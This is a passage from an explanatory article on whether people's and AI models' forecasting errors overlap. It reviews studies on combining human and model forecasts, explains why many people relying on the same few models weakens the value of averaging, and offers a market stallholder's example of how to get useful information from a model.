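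Byun and Wilder show that a similar condition applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invest in a project. But a guarantee against the worst case is a strict standard. Someone who thinks a model is probably good, and can tolerate being wrong occasionally, may reasonably use it without such a guarantee.

### Whether people and models err together

Byun and Wilder compared human and model forecasts of the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. The correlation between people's errors and GPT-5-mini's was 0.22. On questions from ForecastBench, the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5's was 0.96.

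The ForecastBench figure is hard to believe. People's mean squared error on those questions was 0.514, more than twice what they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. GPT-5's error also fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when the researchers asked it for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The researchers may have matched forecasts to outcomes incorrectly. The figure from the survey experiments is better evidence, and it suggests a modest overlap.

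Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors differ from people's by changing the prompt. For example, they asked the model to correct for people's likely mistakes, to reason differently from a person or to ignore background information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, asking for an unreasonable prediction changed the correlation on the survey experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own forecasts got worse, but combining them with people's forecasts cut people's error by about 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the ordinary prompt. A bad forecast can therefore be useful to someone who knows how it tends to err, though it would mislead anyone who took it at face value.

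Other comparisons also suggest that people and models make partly different errors. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared forecasts from ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with prices on 150 prediction markets. The correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.41.

A less accurate forecast can add information that improves a more accurate one, but their separate scores don't show whether it will. On questions from busy prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price had 0.111. Combining them, with about a third of the weight on the system, gave 0.106, better than either. On ForecastBench's market questions, however, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and combining them gave 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone.

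*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models, including GPT-4. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor named it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Combining doctors' and models' diagnoses was more accurate than combining those of doctors alone or models alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), however, combining the best human forecaster of new ventures with the best model did no better than the model alone.

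In all of these studies, a formula combined the forecasts or diagnoses. The results show how much information was available, but a person who reads a model's answer may not use that information as well as the formula did.

### When many people use the same few models

Correlated errors matter more when many people consult the same models. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

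If k forecasts are equally good and unbiased, the error variance of their average is:

σ²(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

Here σ² is the error variance of a single forecast and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two.

| Forecasts averaged | ρ = 0.77 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ² | 0.47σ² |
| 99 | 0.77σ² | 0.21σ² |

Averaging forecasts from three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance by only 15 per cent compared with using one model, and adding more such models cannot reduce it by more than 23 per cent.

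Suppose that Hana and 98 other stallholders order from the same wholesaler, who uses the average of their forecasts to plan deliveries. If they forecast for themselves with a correlation of 0.2, the average has an error variance of 0.21σ². If a third of them copy each of Spiro's three models instead, the wholesaler has only three different forecasts to average, and the error variance rises to 0.85σ². For the average to be as accurate as before, the models' error variance would have to be about a quarter of the stallholders'. Each stallholder might still gain by copying a model that forecasts better than she does, even though the wholesaler's average gets worse.

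Spiro's 0.77 partly reflects chance, though, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and nobody can fully predict the outcome. Suppose every event has a 50 per cent probability, and two forecasters' estimates of it vary independently around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their mistakes about the probability are unrelated, but their errors by Spiro's definition have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't.

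Chance probably explains only part of the models' error. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so about half of the models' squared error was avoidable. Some of the difference may be due to news that the community could follow but the models didn't see.

The models may also have learned some of the answers in training, because they made their forecasts in 2025 about questions that went back to 2019. Spiro flagged the 154 of the 568 questions on which all three models were right and almost certain. Without those, the average correlation was 0.78. This check would miss any answer that only one or two of the models had learned.

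Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards both the models' forecasts and the eventual outcomes. After accounting for the movement towards the outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that models had no influence. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also measured the community's forecasts from February 2023, before any of the three models was released, when few people can have been using ChatGPT to forecast. And Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most people, so they may be less likely to copy a model.

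### Evidence from newer models

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, and two older Qwen models on 3,000 prediction-market questions. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 for those resolved from mid-2025.

If models remember different answers from training, their errors could look less alike on older questions, which would fit the rise. But by the paper's dates, the training data of three of the Claude models ran past the middle of 2025, so those models may have learned some of the later answers too. The correlations are also for squared errors, so they aren't directly comparable with Spiro's 0.77.

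Aitchison and colleagues used 113 Metaculus questions to look for the best way to combine five forecasts, each of which could come from any of five models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. These are small differences from one tournament, and they are reported without margins of error. Similar forecasts also don't necessarily mean shared mistakes, since accurate forecasters should often agree.

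Exchanging forecasts can also make different models slightly more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read one another's forecasts and reasons before revising their own. When all three had started with the same background information, their error fell by about 4 per cent. The same exercise did not improve the forecasts of three copies of one model.

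More capable models may make more similar errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that AI agents traded more alike when they ran on more capable models, whether or not the same company had made the models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes an earlier study of more than 300 models that found the same pattern in their errors.

A majority vote doesn't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

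Agreement can also mean that a question is easy. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) gives the example of a share with a stable price. Several AI advisers may make similar and fairly accurate forecasts for it, but someone who predicted no change might do just as well.

### Getting something new from the model

Hana should record her own forecast before she asks for the model's. This protects her from anchoring and lets her see how much the two forecasts overlap. After 20 Saturdays, she can check whether the model's forecasts just rise and fall with hers, and whether they were closer than hers on the days she was badly wrong. The results may not apply to other subjects. Byun and Wilder learned a way to combine forecasts on some topics and applied it to another, where it sometimes worked about as well as a method learned on that topic and sometimes much worse.

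She can then ask the model what she has missed. Some indirect evidence suggests this could help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked with a model improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone, so they must have gained something other than the right answer. But those questions had known answers, and none of these studies tested whether asking for missing considerations improves people's forecasts.

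The most useful reply would be a fact Hana can check, such as a road closure or a football match near the stall. If the reply includes a closure she hadn't heard about, she can confirm it on the council's website and order less. She has little reason to change her order if the reply includes only the sunny weather she had already taken into account.
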